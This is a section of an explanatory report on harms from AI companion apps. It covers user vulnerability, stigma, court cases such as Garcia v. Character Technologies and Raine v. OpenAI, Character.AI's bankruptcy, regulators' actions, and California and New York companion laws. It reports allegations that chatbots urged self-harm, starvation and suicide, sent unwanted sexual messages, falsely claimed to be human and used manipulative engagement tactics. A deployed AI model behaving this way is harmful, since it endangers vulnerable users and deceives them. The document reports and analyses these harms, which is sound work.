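Researchers need all four rates to tell these situations apart, and a survey of people who already have the feature supplies at most two. A company could measure all four by asking all its new users about loneliness and mental health, then giving the feature to a random half of them.

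### Harms that need no special vulnerability

Some harms do not depend much on who the user is. Loneliness did not cause Replika's advances toward the reviewer who had chosen the "brother" setting. A history of sexual assault could make an unwanted sexual message much more painful, but people without that history can also be disgusted by one. A mistaken safety flag can also hurt people who are not especially vulnerable.

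Other harms depend heavily on the user's condition. Encouragement to skip meals is far more dangerous to someone with an eating disorder than to someone who would dismiss the suggestion, and a chatbot that agrees with paranoid ideas does the most damage to people who have them. Dependence is less closely tied to the user's condition. Lonely people seem more prone to it, but in the British trial a warmer chatbot also made ordinary adults keener on AI companionship.

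These differences affect how companies should prevent harm. A company can make its "brother" setting work, and stop a companion from returning to a subject the user has rejected, without knowing which users are vulnerable. It can fix these problems for everyone, and few users would miss the old behaviour.

The choice is harder when a feature mainly harms vulnerable people and others enjoy it. Suppose the app in the example has 100,000 users, 10% of them vulnerable:

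| Situation | Users harmed | Cases prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the feature | 3,800 | – |
| Only resilient users have it | 2,300 | 1,500 |
| Nobody has it | 1,400 | 2,400 |
| Everyone has it, but nobody is vulnerable | 2,000 | 1,800 |

A vulnerable user with the feature is ten times as likely to be harmed as a resilient one. Even so, 1,800 of the 3,800 people harmed are resilient, because there are so many more resilient users. Among all users, removing the feature would prevent more harm than removing every user's vulnerability, although the reverse is true among vulnerable users alone. A company also has far more control over its features than over its customers' loneliness.

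But if a company removes the feature for everyone, 100 resilient users lose something they may enjoy for each case prevented among them, compared with fewer than seven vulnerable users. The company should probably still remove it if the harm is severe. If the harm is milder, restricting the feature to resilient users looks better, provided the company can tell who they are.

In practice, an app often cannot tell which users a feature will harm. A classifier that looked for loneliness in people's chats would make the same kinds of mistakes as one that looks for suicidal intent, and would require the company to analyse more private conversations. Asking users to switch on the feature avoids the need for a classifier, but the people who want the feature most may be the people it harms. The app could instead make a change for everyone that resilient users would barely notice, such as having companions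 stop endorsing suspicions about users' friends.

### How blaming users creates stigma

Research on vulnerability can help companies and clinicians protect users, but it can easily be used to blame them. Eom and colleagues argue that people who become attached to companions are portrayed as lonely or detached from reality, which obscures the design choices that encourage attachment. They add that stigma makes it harder for users to describe their distress as a legitimate harm. Users who expect to be blamed have little reason to complain to the company or tell a doctor.

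If shame keeps users quiet, the people who do complain may seem like a few odd cases, which makes the user-psychology explanation look stronger than it is. Shame could also distort surveys. In a survey of Character.AI users, only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51.0% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Embarrassment may explain some of the gap, though people who mainly wanted entertainment could also have grown fond of a character.

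Questions about loneliness and mental illness are worth asking despite the stigma, because without them nobody would know which users a feature hurts most. But the wording can make a difference. Dohnány and colleagues suggest that clinicians ask patients how they would describe their relationship with a chatbot, whether it has confirmed beliefs that other people question, and whether it has ever told them to do anything. Patients can answer these questions without first admitting to being lonely or gullible, and the clinician would learn something about the chatbot as well as the patient.

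## Court and regulatory records

When a family sues the maker of a companion app, the family argues that the company designed a defective product. The company may answer that the user misused the app or was already ill, that a chatbot is not legally a product, or that its output is protected speech.

As of 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), an app maker's review of court dockets. Most of the legal record therefore consists of allegations, which are one side's account, and settlements, which end a case without deciding whether that account is true. Formal findings about what a company did are rare.

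| Case | Status | Has anyone ruled on the facts? |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Settled, dismissed in October 2026 | No |
| Three other family suits against Character.AI's maker | Settled, dismissed in October 2026 | No |
| Kentucky against Character.AI's maker | Allegations | No |
| Florida and at least six other states against OpenAI | Allegations | No |
| Italy's data protection authority against Replika's maker | €5 million fine in 2025 | Yes, on privacy and age checks |

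### Defects and causes

A product has a design defect if it is unreasonably dangerous even when the company builds it as planned. A cracked handle on one kettle is a manufacturing defect, but if every kettle of that model tips over when full, the design is defective. American courts usually ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary customer would expect, or whether the company could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost. The injured person does not have to prove carelessness in a strict liability claim, but in a negligence claim they must prove both that the company was careless and that it owed them a duty of care.

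The defect must also have caused the injury. In a civil case, it is enough that this is more likely than not. Suppose that a share *r*₁ of users with some feature come to harm, compared with *r*₀ of similar users without it. For a harmed user who had the feature, the chance that the feature made the difference is roughly:

(*r*₁ − *r*₀) / *r*₁

The chance that a feature caused a user's injury is above one half only if the feature more than doubles the risk. In the invented example from the previous section, the feature raised the risk for vulnerable users from 5% to 20%, so the chance is 75%. For resilient users, whose risk rose from 1% to 2%, it is exactly 50%, and a court requires more than that. A vulnerable user can therefore have the stronger case. No experiment has measured these rates for a serious injury from a companion app, so a court would have to rely on details of the individual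 case, such as the chat log and the timing.

The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of confiding in ChatGPT sued the company that makes it in *Raine v. OpenAI*. In its formal answer in November 2025, OpenAI attributed his death at least partly to his misuse of the product. It also said that he had suicidal thoughts before he began using ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. That count is limited evidence of safety, because a chatbot that often recommends help can still give dangerous replies at other times.

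American courts generally hold defendants responsible for an injury even if the victim was unusually fragile, so a user's earlier illness does not by itself excuse a company. Evidence of the illness helps the defence mainly if it shows that the same harm would have occurred without the product.

### The Garcia ruling

The most important ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. The defendants were Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI; its two founders; and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders.

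According to her complaint, Sewell started using the app in April 2023. Within a couple of months he was withdrawn, and he later quit his basketball team. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder without knowing that he used the app. He had sexual conversations with characters based on *Game of Thrones* and came to feel he was in love with one. In their last exchange, in February 2024, he asked the character what it would think if he came home right away, and it urged him to. Taken alone, those messages look like romantic role-play, so a filter that scored single messages could easily have missed the danger.

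The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether they could support a claim. In an order of 20 May 2025, she let nearly all of it proceed:

| Question | Ruling | What she left undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Is the app a product? | Yes, for claims about defects in the app itself | Whether it was defective |
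| Is the chatbot's output protected speech? | She was "not prepared to hold" that it is | The answer after full evidence |
| Did the company owe users a duty of care? | Garcia alleged enough, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the company could control | Whether it failed in that duty and so caused the death |
| Did the company deceive users? | Garcia alleged enough, because characters insisted that they were real people | Whether this misled Sewell |
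| Could Google be liable? | Yes, if it supplied a defective component or knowingly gave substantial help | Whether it did either |
| Did the company intentionally inflict emotional distress on Garcia? | She dismissed this claim | Nothing |

The ruling on products matters most for the design of companion apps. Courts had generally refused to treat words and ideas as products, including the content of video games and *Dungeons & Dragons* books. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product when an injured person claimed that it had distracted a driver. Conway likewise distinguished Character.AI's content from its design. Garcia complained about what the characters had written, but also that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no reporting mechanism, gave characters human mannerisms and offered no way to exclude indecent content. Conway reasoned that these alleged defects had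 made the harmful conversations possible.

That reasoning is enough to let a case proceed, but it would be harder to prove at trial. The app stores rated Character.AI suitable for ages 12 and over until August 2024. An accurate age check would therefore have let a 14-year-old use the same app, unless the company had also raised the age limit or given teenagers a safer version. The argument about indecent content looks stronger, because a working way to exclude it could have directly prevented the sexual conversations.

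An app's design is also difficult to separate from its words when a language model writes them. An adult whose companion keeps bringing up a fetish is complaining about words, but the company's training and memory software produces them. The user's best argument would probably be that the app provided no working way to stop the messages.

The company argued that its users have a constitutional free-speech right to receive what the characters write. Conway agreed that the company could defend its users' rights. But she thought it had merely compared its characters to those in video games and to people on social media, without explaining why words assembled by a language model are speech. She also drew on a Supreme Court justice's question about whether any person makes an expressive choice when a company leaves the decision to an AI.

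Supporters of the speech defence criticised the ruling. FIRE, an American free-speech group, calls the judge's analysis "cursory" in its summary of *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman, a law professor, describes the court as clearly uncomfortable with the question. The criticism is partly fair, since a ruling that avoids the main defence gives later courts little guidance. But avoiding it was reasonable because the question was new and neither side had yet presented evidence.

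The reasoning about design has more parallels in other cases. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) compares it to lawsuits over social media addiction, in which the plaintiffs challenged endless feeds, notifications, rewards and missing parental controls rather than other users' posts. Many companion apps have similar features, but the social media cases do not show that these features harm companion app users.

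### Settlements and a bankruptcy

Garcia's case never reached trial. In January 2026, the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, and she permanently dropped the case on 15 October. Family suits in Texas, Colorado and New York ended the same month. Moen notes that the New York plaintiff described her agreement as part of a "global settlement" with many claimants. The terms of Garcia's settlement do not appear on the docket.

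The settlement is weak evidence about what happened, since Character Technologies and Google may have expected to lose or may have wanted to avoid an expensive trial in which a grieving mother testified. Because the case settled, no higher court reviewed Conway's ruling.

A referee approved the individual settlements on 11 October. The next day, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes the company as saying that high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" had left it unable to support the business in its present form. The lawsuits were probably one cause of the bankruptcy, but the company also said that AI entertainment had been expensive to develop.

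Character.AI had more than $50 million in debt and a baseline bid of $20 million from Disney when it filed for bankruptcy, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. A year earlier, Disney had demanded that the company remove Disney characters, alleging that some of the chatbots were sexually exploitative and dangerous to children. The bankruptcy court approved bidding rules on 4 November 2026, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

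A buyer could also reverse Character.AI's restrictions on minors, because the company adopted them voluntarily. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) gives this risk as one reason 40 attorneys general intervened. They also want protection for the private conversations the company holds, which include what children and adults said about their mental health.

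Their offices had investigated the company and identified "potential" violations of consumer and privacy law. Because these offices can demand documents, their claim deserves more weight than a newspaper's suspicion, but it is not a finding that the company broke the law.

### State lawsuits

On 8 January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to bring a chatbot-harm case, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The Kentucky Attorney General's complaint, *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), describes the app as defective, but its first two counts rest on the state's consumer protection law. Kentucky can therefore argue that the company misled the public about the app's safety, whereas Garcia needed to connect a defect to one boy's death.

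Character.AI promised on its website in early 2024 that the product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others". Kentucky can compare that promise with what the chatbots wrote. The state seeks a court order to make the app safer and civil penalties of up to $2,000 for each wilful violation.

Kentucky at first blacked out many of the chats in its complaint. In October 2026 it filed an unredacted version, which Horwitz (2026) described in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*. The state alleges that in 2025 one chatbot insulted a user who was unhappy with their appearance and advised them to starve themselves, and that another encouraged a user who was thinking about self-harm. According to the complaint, a user emailed the company's help centre in March 2025 to report that a chatbot had turned aggressive and told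 them to throw themselves off a bridge, and received an automated reply promising to look into it.

Nobody outside the case can tell what came before these chats, or whether some of the users were testing the app. The first two users seem to have raised the subject themselves, so the main complaint is about how the chatbots replied. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes failed attempts to reproduce this behavior, but the company had added safety measures by then, and a few attempts by one reporter would probably miss a rare failure.

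The state also criticises the safety interventions. It cites a journalist's test in which a warning appeared only after a chatbot had promoted extreme dieting, and the warning did not end or meaningfully change the conversation. It alleges that teenagers could change the email address on their account to get round the usage reports that Character.AI sent to parents.

Character Technologies might invoke Section 230, an American law that generally protects online services from liability for what third parties post, by arguing that other users wrote many of its characters. Kentucky replies in advance that the company's own model generates the messages. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have rejected this defence for chatbots, but Conway did not address Section 230 in *Garcia*. Kentucky's reply is persuasive for the messages, but less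 so for a harmful premise that another user wrote into a character.

Character.AI is no longer the main target of lawsuits. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint alleges that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide, and it seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. At least six more states sued on 14 October, also under consumer protection law. As of late October, no court had ruled on any of these suits.

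By June, more than 20 lawsuits were pending against OpenAI, but only some of the allegations concern companion-like use. The boy in the Raine case had confided in ChatGPT for months, whereas a person who plans a shooting with a chatbot's help may have no relationship with it.

### What regulators have found

Italy's data protection authority is the clearest example of a regulator that has reached findings. In 2025 it fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million. The authority concluded that when it issued its emergency order in February 2023, Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for processing users' data and had given them inadequate privacy information. The app also had no age checks, although Luka said it excluded minors.

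The finding is partly about design, because the missing age check was a design choice. But the authority did not decide whether Replika's sexual messages or its way of building attachment had injured anyone. It could act under privacy law without doing so.

American regulators had moved more slowly. In January 2025, the Young People's Alliance and two other advocacy groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. They alleged that Replika used deceptive advertising and manipulative design to make users emotionally dependent. Anyone can file such a complaint, and the agency does not have to act on it.

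In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm, particularly to children. An order does not mean that a company has broken the law. The answers could still be useful because they cover decisions that app inspectors and users cannot see.

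### What companion laws require

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Their main provisions, as enacted, are:

| | California, SB 243 | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the companion is not human | If a reasonable person could be misled; for known minors, always, and repeated every three hours | For everyone, at the start and every three hours |
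| Suicide and self-harm | The company must have a protocol to prevent such content and refer users to crisis services, and must publish it | The company must have a protocol to detect such statements and refer users to crisis services |
| Sexual content | Reasonable measures to keep explicit images, and direct suggestions to take part in sexual conduct, from known minors | No rule |
| Design that prolongs use | A suggestion to take a break, with the three-hourly notice to known minors | No rule |
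| Enforcement | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

Neither law does much about unprompted content for adults. New York's definition of a companion includes unprompted questions about a user's emotions, but the law does not restrict them. California's protocol could cover some unprompted content, since it must prevent a chatbot from producing material that encourages suicide, whoever raised the subject. The messages Nomi sent to the podcaster the day after his test seem a clear case. But neither law helps an adult who receives unwanted sexual messages from a companion.

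The laws do equally little about design that keeps users engaged. An earlier draft of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique slot machines use, but legislators removed that provision. A suggestion to take a break is a much weaker measure because it leaves the rest of the app's design unchanged.

Some newer laws go further. A 2026 Washington law, House Bill 2225, requires hourly reminders for minors, as Connecticut's SB 5 does. It also requires companies to take reasonable measures against manipulative engagement techniques with minors, such as a companion acting hurt or abandoned when the user wants to leave. The farewell experiments tested similar tactics, but the one that kept people chatting longest was a curiosity hook, which involves no display of distress. China's ban on services that induce emotional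 dependence is broader, but it is hard to know when a company has broken it, while a rule against a particular kind of reply is easier to check.

The California and New York laws also contain no real protection against false positives. From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report each year how many crisis referrals they have issued. They do not have to report how many went to people who were in no danger, or give users a way to appeal. A company could comply while sending a referral after every sad remark, and its reported total would not show whether the referrals helped.

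The two laws also do not require strict age checks. California's extra duties apply when a company knows that a user is a minor, which gives a careless company a reason not to find out. Stricter checks would address this problem but reduce adults' privacy.

### What lawsuits can reveal

Lawyers can demand records that researchers rarely see. Kentucky alleges, for example, that Character Technologies tracks use by age group, including declared minors and children under 13. If internal figures confirm this, the company could hardly argue that it did not know children used the app. Internal emails could also show whether staff knew about unwanted sexual messages and what they decided to do about them.

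Much of this material never becomes public. Courts often let companies keep commercial documents confidential, and a settlement can end a case before anyone presents them at trial. In Garcia's case, the public record contains a few short excerpts from about ten months of use, and her lawyers chose them to support her claim. A complete log would show who first raised sex or suicide, how often the characters tried to change the subject, and whether the app ever suggested getting help.

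Even a complete log would be only partial evidence of cause, because it would contain what Sewell and the characters wrote but not how he would have fared without them. His parents noticed the decline after he started using the app, which supports Garcia's account, but mental illness can also begin at that age for other reasons. Medical and school records from before April 2023 would help, and a court can obtain those too.

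Lawsuits are also a highly unrepresentative sample of harms. A family whose child has died may find a lawyer willing to take the case, but an adult who had nightmares or a paying customer who resents a blue badge probably will not. Nobody will bring a $1,000 claim that costs $50,000 to pursue unless the law makes the company pay a winning plaintiff's legal fees, as SB 243 does. The cases described here therefore provide a good deal of evidence about teenagers and suicide, but very little about unwanted sexual messages to adults or mistaken safety flags.

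Courts are also likely to see more cases about missed crises than about false alarms, which adds to companies' incentive to set low thresholds for intervening. Character.AI announced a suicide-prevention pop-up, triggered by certain phrases, on the day Garcia sued, though it was probably already working on the feature.
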